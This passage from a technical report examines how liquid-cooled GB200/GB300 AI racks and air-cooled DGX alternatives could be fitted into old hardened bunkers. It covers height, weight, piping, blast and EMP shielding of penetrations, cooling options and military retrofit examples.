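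If a rack is laid down to fit under a low door, the room must be high enough to stand it up again. A rack 2,236 millimeters tall and 600 millimeters wide measures 2,315 millimeters from corner to corner, so the room must be at least that high. HPE's rack needs 2,566 millimeters. Any rack laid down would also have to be empty of coolant, and the manufacturer would have to agree that the frame and cables can take the strain.

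Trucks can drive into Cheyenne Mountain, so the tunnel is unlikely to be the problem. Patton rode in on a bus and described vehicles bringing computers in past the blast doors. But Patton climbed a short set of metal steps to enter one of the buildings, and found small rooms with dropped ceilings. Moving a rack the last few meters might require a crane or lifting platform, and perhaps a new opening in the steel wall. Racks bound for an upper floor would also need a freight elevator, because many passenger elevators have a limit of 2,500 to 3,500 pounds, which leaves little or nothing for the trolley and its crew once the rack is aboard.

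Moving the rack in parts would reduce the weight. HPE lists the base rack and the compute trays under separate order codes, though it doesn't mention delivering them separately. If each tray weighs 29 kilograms, as Lenovo's does, removing all 18 takes off about 1,150 pounds and leaves roughly 2,150, or 540 on each of the rack's four feet. Draining the coolant would take off a little more, and HPE sells equipment for filling and draining the loop on site. The rack would still be just as tall, and making it shorter would mean cutting down or dismantling the frame, which holds the busbar, the manifolds and the cable cartridges in alignment.

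### Space above and below the rack

The rack also needs space for its connections. In a room 3 meters high, a 12-inch raised floor reduces the available height to about 2.7 meters. That leaves 20 centimeters above HPE's rack or 46 above Supermicro's, and the pipes, busways and network cables may all have to fit there.

HPE offers power and coolant connections at either the top or the bottom of the rack. Bottom connections free space overhead but take up space under the floor. A water pipe 10 centimeters across is about 15 centimeters across with insulation, so two crossing pipes fill the whole 12 inches (30 centimeters) under the floor. If the cold air that a GB200 or GB300 still needs comes from under the floor, the pipes also block it.

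Overhead pipes add weight to the ceiling. A steel pipe of this size weighs about 24 kilograms per meter when full of water, and the loop needs a supply pipe and a return pipe, so a 10-meter run adds almost half a ton. In a building designed to withstand shock, the supports also have to keep the pipes from swinging into the racks.

### Keeping out blast

Every pipe, duct and cable into a hardened site needs a hole in the outer wall. *Blast valves* in the air ducts have to close fast to keep out the blast wave. At an overpressure of 100 psi, the wave front travels at nearly 900 meters per second and gets through a 10-meter duct in about a hundredth of a second.

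The force on a closed valve is the pressure multiplied by the area, so large air openings are much harder to protect than pipes. Ten racks cooled by radiators would need an air intake of about 15 square meters, as calculated earlier. At 100 psi, the valves across that intake would have to withstand 2.3 million pounds of force. The same pressure would exert about 1,200 pounds on a valve closing a 10-centimeter pipe.

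Water pipes have a different weakness, called *hydraulic surge* or water hammer. Water barely compresses, so if a blast strikes an exposed reservoir or pipe, the pressure can travel through the water into the site. A valve that closes too fast can produce a surge by itself:

pressure rise = density × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed

In a steel pipe, a pressure wave travels at roughly 1,300 meters per second. Stopping water that flows at 2 meters per second raises the pressure by about 2.6 megapascals, or nearly 400 psi. The full surge occurs if the valve closes before the wave has traveled to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes 0.15 seconds in a pipe 100 meters long. A slower valve produces a smaller surge but gives the blast more time to get in. Designers can add surge tanks or relief valves to absorb the pressure. These should be upstream of the CDU to protect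 its heat exchanger.

### Keeping out radio waves

The metal walls of a shielded room have to keep out an electromagnetic pulse, and an unprotected hole lets part of it in. A metal pipe can solve this because radio waves fade quickly inside a tube that is narrow compared with their wavelength. Waves above a certain *cutoff frequency* still pass through. Engineers call a pipe used this way a *waveguide below cutoff*.

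For a round pipe, ETS-Lindgren's *Waveguide Feed-through (Pipe Penetrations)* (2012) gives the formula:

cutoff frequency = speed of light ÷ (3.412 × radius)

The US Department of Defense requires a cutoff frequency of at least 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), which limits an empty pipe to an inside diameter of 11.7 centimeters. A 10-centimeter pipe has a cutoff of about 1.76 GHz. The metal section must also be long enough to weaken a 1 GHz wave by 80 decibels, to a ten-thousandth of its field strength. A 10-centimeter pipe needs about 30 centimeters to do this. ETS-Lindgren's rule of thumb, four times the diameter, gives 40 centimeters, about 10 centimeters more than needed.

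Radio waves travel about nine times slower in water than in air, which lowers the cutoff of a full pipe by the same factor, to about 0.2 GHz. The Department's definition of the cutoff takes account of the material inside the pipe, so a strict reading of the 1.5 GHz limit would allow a water pipe only 1.3 centimeters wide. Military specifications nevertheless allow steel pipes up to 4 inches wide for services such as fire mains. Water absorbs radio waves at these frequencies, which probably offsets some of the effect of the lower cutoff. The safest course is to test the shield with the pipes full, and the Department already requires acceptance tests with every opening in its normal operating condition.

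A 10-centimeter pipe carrying water at 2 meters per second delivers about 16 liters each second. If the water warms by 10 °C, it removes about 660 kW, enough to cover the liquid-cooled heat of five GB200 racks with some capacity left over. The supply and return pipes each need a hole in the wall.

Removing 660 kW with air that warms by 15 °C would take about 37 cubic meters per second. At 10 meters per second, each duct would need an opening of 3.7 square meters, more than 450 times the area of the pipe. An open duct that size would let radio waves through, so it needs a metal honeycomb, a panel of many small waveguides side by side. Under the 1.5 GHz rule, square cells may be at most 10 centimeters wide, so each duct needs about 370. The honeycomb also resists the airflow, and the Corps tells designers to specify the allowable pressure drop. Putting the air conditioners inside the shield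 and bringing in only chilled water would avoid the large ducts, but all that air would still have to be distributed to the racks.

The Department aims for fewer than 20 pipes and fewer than 10 ventilation openings through the whole shield. Three pairs of 10-centimeter pipes would carry almost 2 megawatts of heat, enough for 15 GB300 racks even if water removed all their heat. The number of pipes is therefore unlikely to constrain a small AI installation, unless an old site has already used its allowance on pipes for fuel, drainage, drinking water and fire mains.

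For wider pipes, the Department's first choice is an insert that divides the pipe into smaller channels. If that isn't practical, the pipe and everything it connects to need a second shield inside the first, which can be the metal of the piping itself. Rubber or plastic hoses can't pass through the shield and must connect to metal pipe on each side. The metal section can't have a plastic or glass lining, so the usual ways of protecting old pipes from rust can't be used there.

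These limits come from the 1998 text but still matter for new work. NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026), a guide specification led by the US Navy's construction command, requires compliance with the standard and cites a version with a 2021 notice. It also requires waveguides on all pipes, air ducts and fiber-optic cables that cross the shield.

Some civilian sites may want to block higher frequencies. At its strictest level, *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* (2019), from the US infrastructure security agency CISA, recommends at least 80 decibels of protection up to 10 GHz. An empty pipe would have to be narrower than 1.8 centimeters for its cutoff frequency to exceed 10 GHz. Matching the cross-sectional area of one 10-centimeter pipe would take more than 30 such tubes, and matching its flow would take even more because narrow tubes resist flow more.

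Electrical cables can't use a waveguide, because a wire through it would carry the pulse inside. The Department requires a filter and surge protection on each conductor. For utility power, a test pulse of 2,500 amperes outside must leave no more than 10 amperes inside. The filters also carry the room's normal current, so old ones sized for 100 amperes would have to be replaced before the room could feed a GB300 through the 230-ampere supply described earlier. Data connections are simpler, because optical fiber has no metal conductor and AI racks already use it for most long connections.

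Any new hole requires retesting that part of the shield. A site that once cooled a large computer with water may already have suitable metal pipe sections in the wall, and reusing them would avoid the cutting and some of the testing.

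## Ways to fit AI hardware into an old room

A room that can't house a GB200 NVL72 may still run 72 similar GPUs in air-cooled servers with eight GPUs each. These servers fit through ordinary doors, can stand in separate cabinets and don't need water pipes. An owner who wants the single rack can instead change how the room removes the rack's heat, but this takes more building work.

### One rack or nine

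NVIDIA rates the DGX B200, an air-cooled server with eight GPUs, at up to 14.3 kW. Nine of them draw up to 129 kW, almost as much as one GB200 rack. Putting each server in its own rack cuts the power per rack to about a ninth of the GB200 rack's.

| | One GB200 NVL72 | Nine DGX B200 servers, one per rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| Total power | 132 kW | 129 kW |
| Power per rack | 132 kW | 14.3 kW |
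| Floor area, including aisles | 3 square meters | 27 square meters |
| Power per square meter | 44 kW | 4.8 kW |
| Heat into the room air | 17 kW | 129 kW |
| GPU memory | 13.4 TB | 13.0 TB |
| Heaviest item to bring in | About 1,500 kg | 142 kg |

Each of the nine racks stays below the roughly 20 kW that air can practically remove in an old room. A server's fans move 0.73 cubic meters of air per second, and the air warms by about 16 °C as it passes through. Under a two-meter-wide strip of 12-inch raised floor, that air would travel at 1.2 meters per second, compared with 12 meters per second for the air cooling a 132 kW rack. The servers can run on air at up to 35 °C, so a room at the 24 °C that IBM wanted for its mainframes is cool enough.

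The weight and wiring are also much easier to accommodate. Each server, in a typical 300-pound cabinet, averages 22 pounds per square foot over 28 square feet, which even an office floor can hold. The servers run on 200 to 240 volts. Each of the Cray-1's three-phase circuits can carry 17 kW, so the six circuits that can't run a GB200 rack could run six of these servers, with 48 GPUs in total.

Spreading the GPUs out doesn't reduce the total heat, and all of it now enters the room air. At 4.8 kW per square meter, the room would still have about three times the heat density of a server room of the 2000s. An owner could match the older density by giving each server 9 square meters, or 81 square meters in all. In a sealed site, the servers also need chillers for all their heat, which raises the load on the reservoir to about 161 kW, compared with 136 kW for a GB200. Ten days of operation would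 use 343,000 gallons of water instead of about 290,000.

Air-cooled servers also tend to do less work per watt. In a full-load test in *Cooling Matters* (2025), an air-cooled server with eight H100 GPUs drew 8.16 kW and a liquid-cooled one drew 6.99 kW. The liquid-cooled server was also about 17 percent faster, so the air-cooled one used roughly 37 percent more energy for the same work.

The newer DGX B300 fits old rooms almost as well. NVIDIA lists it at 14.5 kW and 168 kg, with 2.3 TB of GPU memory, but its cooling air can be no warmer than 30 °C. Supermicro's *NVIDIA AI Factories HGX B300* puts four comparable servers in a rack, drawing 60 kW in total, but an owner can install one per rack instead. 2CRSi points out that Rubin has no air-cooled version, so the option ends with this generation.

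### What the slower network costs

Inside a GB200 rack, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to any of the others. In a DGX B200, only the eight GPUs in the same server share a link that fast. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* gives the speed between B200 servers as 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU, one-eighteenth of the speed within a GB200 rack. The network ports on a DGX B300 are twice as fast, which halves the gap to ninefold.

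The speed of the links between GPUs matters most for *mixture-of-experts* models, which include most of the largest current models. Each layer contains many separate sections, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that every token passes through. If the experts are on different GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange data twice per layer, or about 120 times for each token. A fast link can deliver most of the data while the GPUs are calculating, but with a slow link they have to wait for it.

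SemiAnalysis measured how many tokens per second each GPU produced when running DeepSeek R1 for many users at once. The result depended on how fast each user's answer had to appear.

| Tokens per second for each user | Output per GPU of a GB200 NVL72, relative to B200 servers |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.15 times |
| 75 | 1.35 times |
| 125 | 4.39 times |
| 175 | 1.93 times |
| 225 | 1.09 times |
| 275 | 0.82 times |

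People read at roughly 5 tokens per second, so 25 tokens per second is plenty for someone reading an answer. At that speed, the shared link adds only 15 percent. Higher speeds matter more for AI agents, which may write thousands of tokens before they produce anything a person reads.

A command post would also have far fewer users than a commercial service. With 24 or 25 simultaneous requests, both systems generated more than 220 tokens per second for each request, although the B200 setup used 44 GPUs and the GB200 setup 36. Separate servers would lose little performance when serving a few dozen people.

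A newer benchmark, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T*, replays real sessions with coding agents. At 110 tokens per second per user, B200 servers produced 14 percent more output per GPU than the GB200 rack, but at 169 the rack produced 80 percent more. Output per megawatt is the better comparison for a bunker with limited power. By that measure, the B200 servers led by 25 percent at the lower speed and the rack led by 65 percent at the higher one.

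Most of the benefit doesn't require all 72 GPUs to share a link. *FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three mixture-of-experts models on a GB200 rack. Spreading the experts over more than four GPUs raised output by 22 to 114 percent, but groups of 16 or 32 always did better than groups of 64. An eight-GPU server would get part of this gain.

Training can also run across the slower network, with some loss of speed. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a training setup on GB200 racks in which keeping each group of experts inside a single rack increased overall speed by 20 percent. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports training on B300 servers, where any group of more than eight GPUs had to use the external network. Each GPU had an unusually fast connection to that network, and the paper warns that the same methods might do worse on a cheaper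 one.

### How many GPUs a model needs

Supermicro's *SuperServer srs-gb200-nvl72* lists up to 13.4 TB of GPU memory for the rack. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. At 4 bits each, they take up about 0.8 TB, so the rack could store 16 copies. A single DGX B200 could hold one copy, with about 0.6 TB left for users' current conversations.

A site that only runs a finished model may therefore need one rack, or even one server. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs mainly because it requires so many calculations. A job that occupies 10,000 GPUs for three months would keep a 72-GPU rack of the same chips busy for about 35 years. ASHRAE's *Retrofit & Modernization Strategies* likewise describes running models as much easier to fit into existing buildings than training them.

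### Limiting GPU power

Operators can cap the power of each GPU in software, without building work. On the DGX B200, each GPU's maximum also drops from 1,000 watts to 800 if two of the system's six power cords lose power.

A GPU's last few hundred watts often add little speed. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested H100 and H200 GPUs on large matrix multiplications. Between 500 and 700 watts, each additional 100 watts increased speed by only about 10 percent. Lowering the cap from 700 to 500 watts would cut power by 29 percent and speed by about 17 percent.

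A power cap can also be too low. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), Blackwell GPUs answering one request at a time generated about 48 tokens per second at any cap from 400 to 600 watts, because they were mostly waiting for data from memory. At 300 watts they slowed by a factor of 3.1, and the energy per token rose to 2.5 times its level at 400 watts. But when four requests arrived every second, the 300-watt cap used the least energy per token. Operators therefore need to test a cap with the work they plan to run.

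Some jobs draw well below a GPU's rated power. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) measured B200 and B300 GPUs drawing between 36 and 97 percent of rated power. The lowest figures came from image-recognition models that run many small calculations with pauses between them. A large transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, used 92 percent or more, so a site running language models shouldn't count on drawing much less than rated power.

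Capping each GPU in a GB200 rack at 800 watts instead of 1,200 would reduce the rack's draw to about 103 kW. A site with 1,000 kW for computers could then run nine racks instead of seven. With the same number of racks, a reservoir would absorb their heat for about 28 percent longer. But the rack draws about 40 kW even when its GPUs are nearly idle, so no cap would let an old room's air cooling handle it. A cap also doesn't change the rack's weight or height.

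### Rear-door heat exchangers

A *rear-door heat exchanger* is a coil of water pipes, usually with fans, that replaces the back door of a rack. It cools the hot air leaving the rack, so the room's air conditioners have little heat to remove. Supermicro's *Rear Door Heat Exchanger* lists a door that can remove up to 50 kW and uses up to 3.3 kW itself. Three DGX B200 servers give off 43 kW, so three racks with these doors could hold all nine servers.

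Each of the three racks would need about 61 liters of water per minute if the water warmed by 10 °C. The water also has to be colder than the room. A GB200's cold plates can use facility water at 41 °C, but water that warm would heat the air passing through a rear door. In a sealed site, the doors would need a chiller long before the cold plates did.

A 50 kW cooling door can remove the 17 kW of heat that an NVL72's liquid cooling leaves in the air, but it can't cool the whole rack by itself. HPE offers one as an option for its GB300 system. Researchers at UC Davis compared seven cooling methods and called liquid cooling combined with a door particularly practical for buildings running short of cooling capacity. The door would help most in a room with several racks, though the chillers would still have to remove the same total heat.

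### Liquid-to-air units

Supermicro also offers *liquid-to-air* units that cool GB200 racks in buildings with no cooling tower or water supply. They come in 180 and 240 kW versions. A pump circulates coolant between the rack and a large radiator, and fans blow the heat from the radiator into the room.

A liquid-to-air unit cools the chips with liquid but releases the heat into the room, which still has to remove all of it, including the unit's own. The 200 kW unit in Supermicro's *Liquid-to-Air (L2A) Sidecar CDU* uses up to 19 kW. With a GB200 rack, it could put 151 kW into the room air, about as much heat as 30 ordinary racks at 5 kW each. Removing that heat would take 43 tons of refrigeration.

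The unit also weighs 1,145 kg without coolant and is 1.1 meters wide, too wide for many single doors. The rack and the unit together cover about 2.2 square meters, so the heat density falls by only about two-thirds, to 69 kW per square meter of equipment.

Delta makes a 150 kW liquid-to-air cooling unit, which ASRock Rack displayed with a Vera Rubin NVL72 at the Computex trade show in 2026. According to ServeTheHome's *Delta’s GoCool-150 Goes Big To Enable 150kW Liquid-To-Air Cooling*, it moves 8.3 cubic meters of air per second and uses 18 kW. One unit couldn't cool a Vera Rubin rack at the rack's highest setting of 227 kW. The unit's 32 fans can each produce up to 81 decibels, or about 96 together, so nobody could work comfortably nearby.

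A liquid-to-air unit is best suited to a big room that once held dozens of ordinary racks and still has its air conditioners. Even there, all the hot air would come out in one place, so the room would need a way to carry it back to the air conditioners.

Amazon developed its own liquid-to-air unit, the In-Row Heat Exchanger, for the GB200. A company executive said existing products took up too much floor space, required major changes to data centers or used much more water, according to TechRadar's *AWS is working on proprietary innovative cooling tech*. Amazon's unit fits into its data centers without infrastructure changes, but those sites have far more air cooling than an old bunker. ASHRAE accepts liquid-to-air units as an upgrade path for older buildings but advises against using them at scale because they are inefficient.

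In a sealed site, the chillers would have to remove all 151 kW of heat, which would put about 189 kW into the reservoir. The reservoir would warm nearly 40 percent faster than with a GB200 on a water loop. Nine air-cooled servers release less heat into the room and need no radiator, so the liquid-to-air unit is worth having only if the work needs the shared link.

### A new water loop

Bringing chilled water to a CDU removes most of the heat without involving the room air, but it takes much more work. Contractors have to run supply and return pipes from the chillers, find space for the CDU and its connections, and test everything for leaks. UC Davis considers full liquid cooling impractical for most existing buildings because of the plumbing, the special servers and the upfront cost, although a hybrid system like the GB200's is only moderately difficult to install.

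HPE's coolant distribution unit (CDU) can remove 1.3 MW of heat and serves up to eight GB300 racks, but it could cool only five Vera Rubin racks at 227 kW each. The CDU needs three-phase power at 380 to 480 volts, so a room with only 208 volts needs a new electrical supply for the cooling as well as for the rack.

| Equipment for 72 GPUs | Heat into room air | Heat into building water at the racks | Water temperature |
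|---|---|---|---|
| Nine DGX B200 servers, one per rack | 129 kW | None | Not applicable |
| The same servers in three racks with rear doors | Close to 0 | Up to 139 kW | Colder than the room |
| GB200 with a liquid-to-air unit | Up to 151 kW | None | Not applicable |
| GB200 with a CDU | 17 kW | 115 kW | Up to 41 °C |
| GB200 with a CDU and a rear door | Close to 0 | Up to 135 kW | Up to 41 °C for the CDU; colder than the room for the door |

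A water loop solves the density problem inside the room but does not change the limits on chillers, stored water, doors and floors. ASHRAE advises owners to trace every pipe and circuit breaker by hand before designing a retrofit, because old drawings are often wrong. This seems especially sensible for a bunker that several generations of engineers have altered.

### A prefabricated module

The most drastic option is to put the hardware in a *prefabricated module* beside the site instead of in the old room. A factory builds the module as a small computer room inside a steel enclosure, with racks, cooling and electrical equipment. The old room's floor, doors and air ducts no longer matter, but the module is outside the walls that made the site attractive, and hardening it would amount to building a new bunker.

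A site with a road tunnel could put the module inside. At Cheyenne Mountain, it might stand on the rock floor of a chamber instead of in one of the buildings mounted on springs, but it would then need its own protection from shock. It would also share chillers, generators and reservoirs with the rest of the site. Height could be a problem here too, because a standard shipping container is about 2.39 meters high inside, which leaves 15 centimeters above Supermicro's rack but is too low for HPE's.

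### Retrofits in military buildings

On July 22, 2026, the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, commissioned a DGX GB300, NVIDIA's own version of the GB300 NVL72, in an older computer room. The school calls it the first in the US military. The room wasn't suited to the system's power density or liquid cooling, according to Vertiv's *Redefining national defense with AI*.

The conversion used nearly every kind of equipment that a bunker would need. Vertiv lists a 480-volt UPS, two power distribution units and three coolant distribution units (CDUs) connected to the building's chilled water. Rear-door coolers remove the heat that the cold plates don't, and anchors hold the racks to the floor in an earthquake. Three CDUs are a lot for 72 GPUs, so at least one is presumably a spare.

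The project is a poor guide to cost, because NVIDIA donated the computer and other companies contributed infrastructure, storage and expertise. It is also a poor guide to construction time. The research agreement behind it dates from 2024, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NVIDIA DGX GB300*, but the two years until the ceremony included far more than building work. The room is on a university campus, with outside power and ordinary cooling, so the project doesn't show how long such a rack could run in a sealed bunker.

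An upgrade at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State is an example of what the military installs for ordinary computing. The U.S. Army replaced 160 UPS batteries and added a backup generator, new flooring, two 40-ton chillers and barriers that keep hot exhaust away from the servers' intakes. One 40-ton chiller can remove 141 kW, so even if the two chillers cooled nothing but a single GB200 rack, only one of them would be a spare.

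For much larger AI systems, the U.S. Army prefers to build new facilities. Its *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* describes plans for private companies to build on underused military land, including about 1,200 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

Commercial owners have more experience with retrofits but rarely publish what they paid. The consultancy STL Partners estimates in *The hidden economics of liquid-cooled data centre retrofits* that converting a building can be much cheaper than constructing a new liquid-cooled one. In its model, a retrofit becomes attractive when the operator can charge about 25 percent more for the space, which returns roughly twice the investment. A government bunker has no tenants to charge, so only the comparison of building costs applies.

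The time needed depends partly on whether the existing computers can be switched off. *Risk-informed multi-objective techno-economic assessment*, a study of older air-cooled data centers of 1 to 4 MW, lists the need to keep operating as one reason why replacing everything is often impractical. This problem is more severe in a command center. Amazon took four months to turn the first design of its liquid cooling into a prototype, and another 11 to deliver the first production unit. A bunker's owner can avoid that development time by buying finished equipment, but still has to install it around computers that must stay on.
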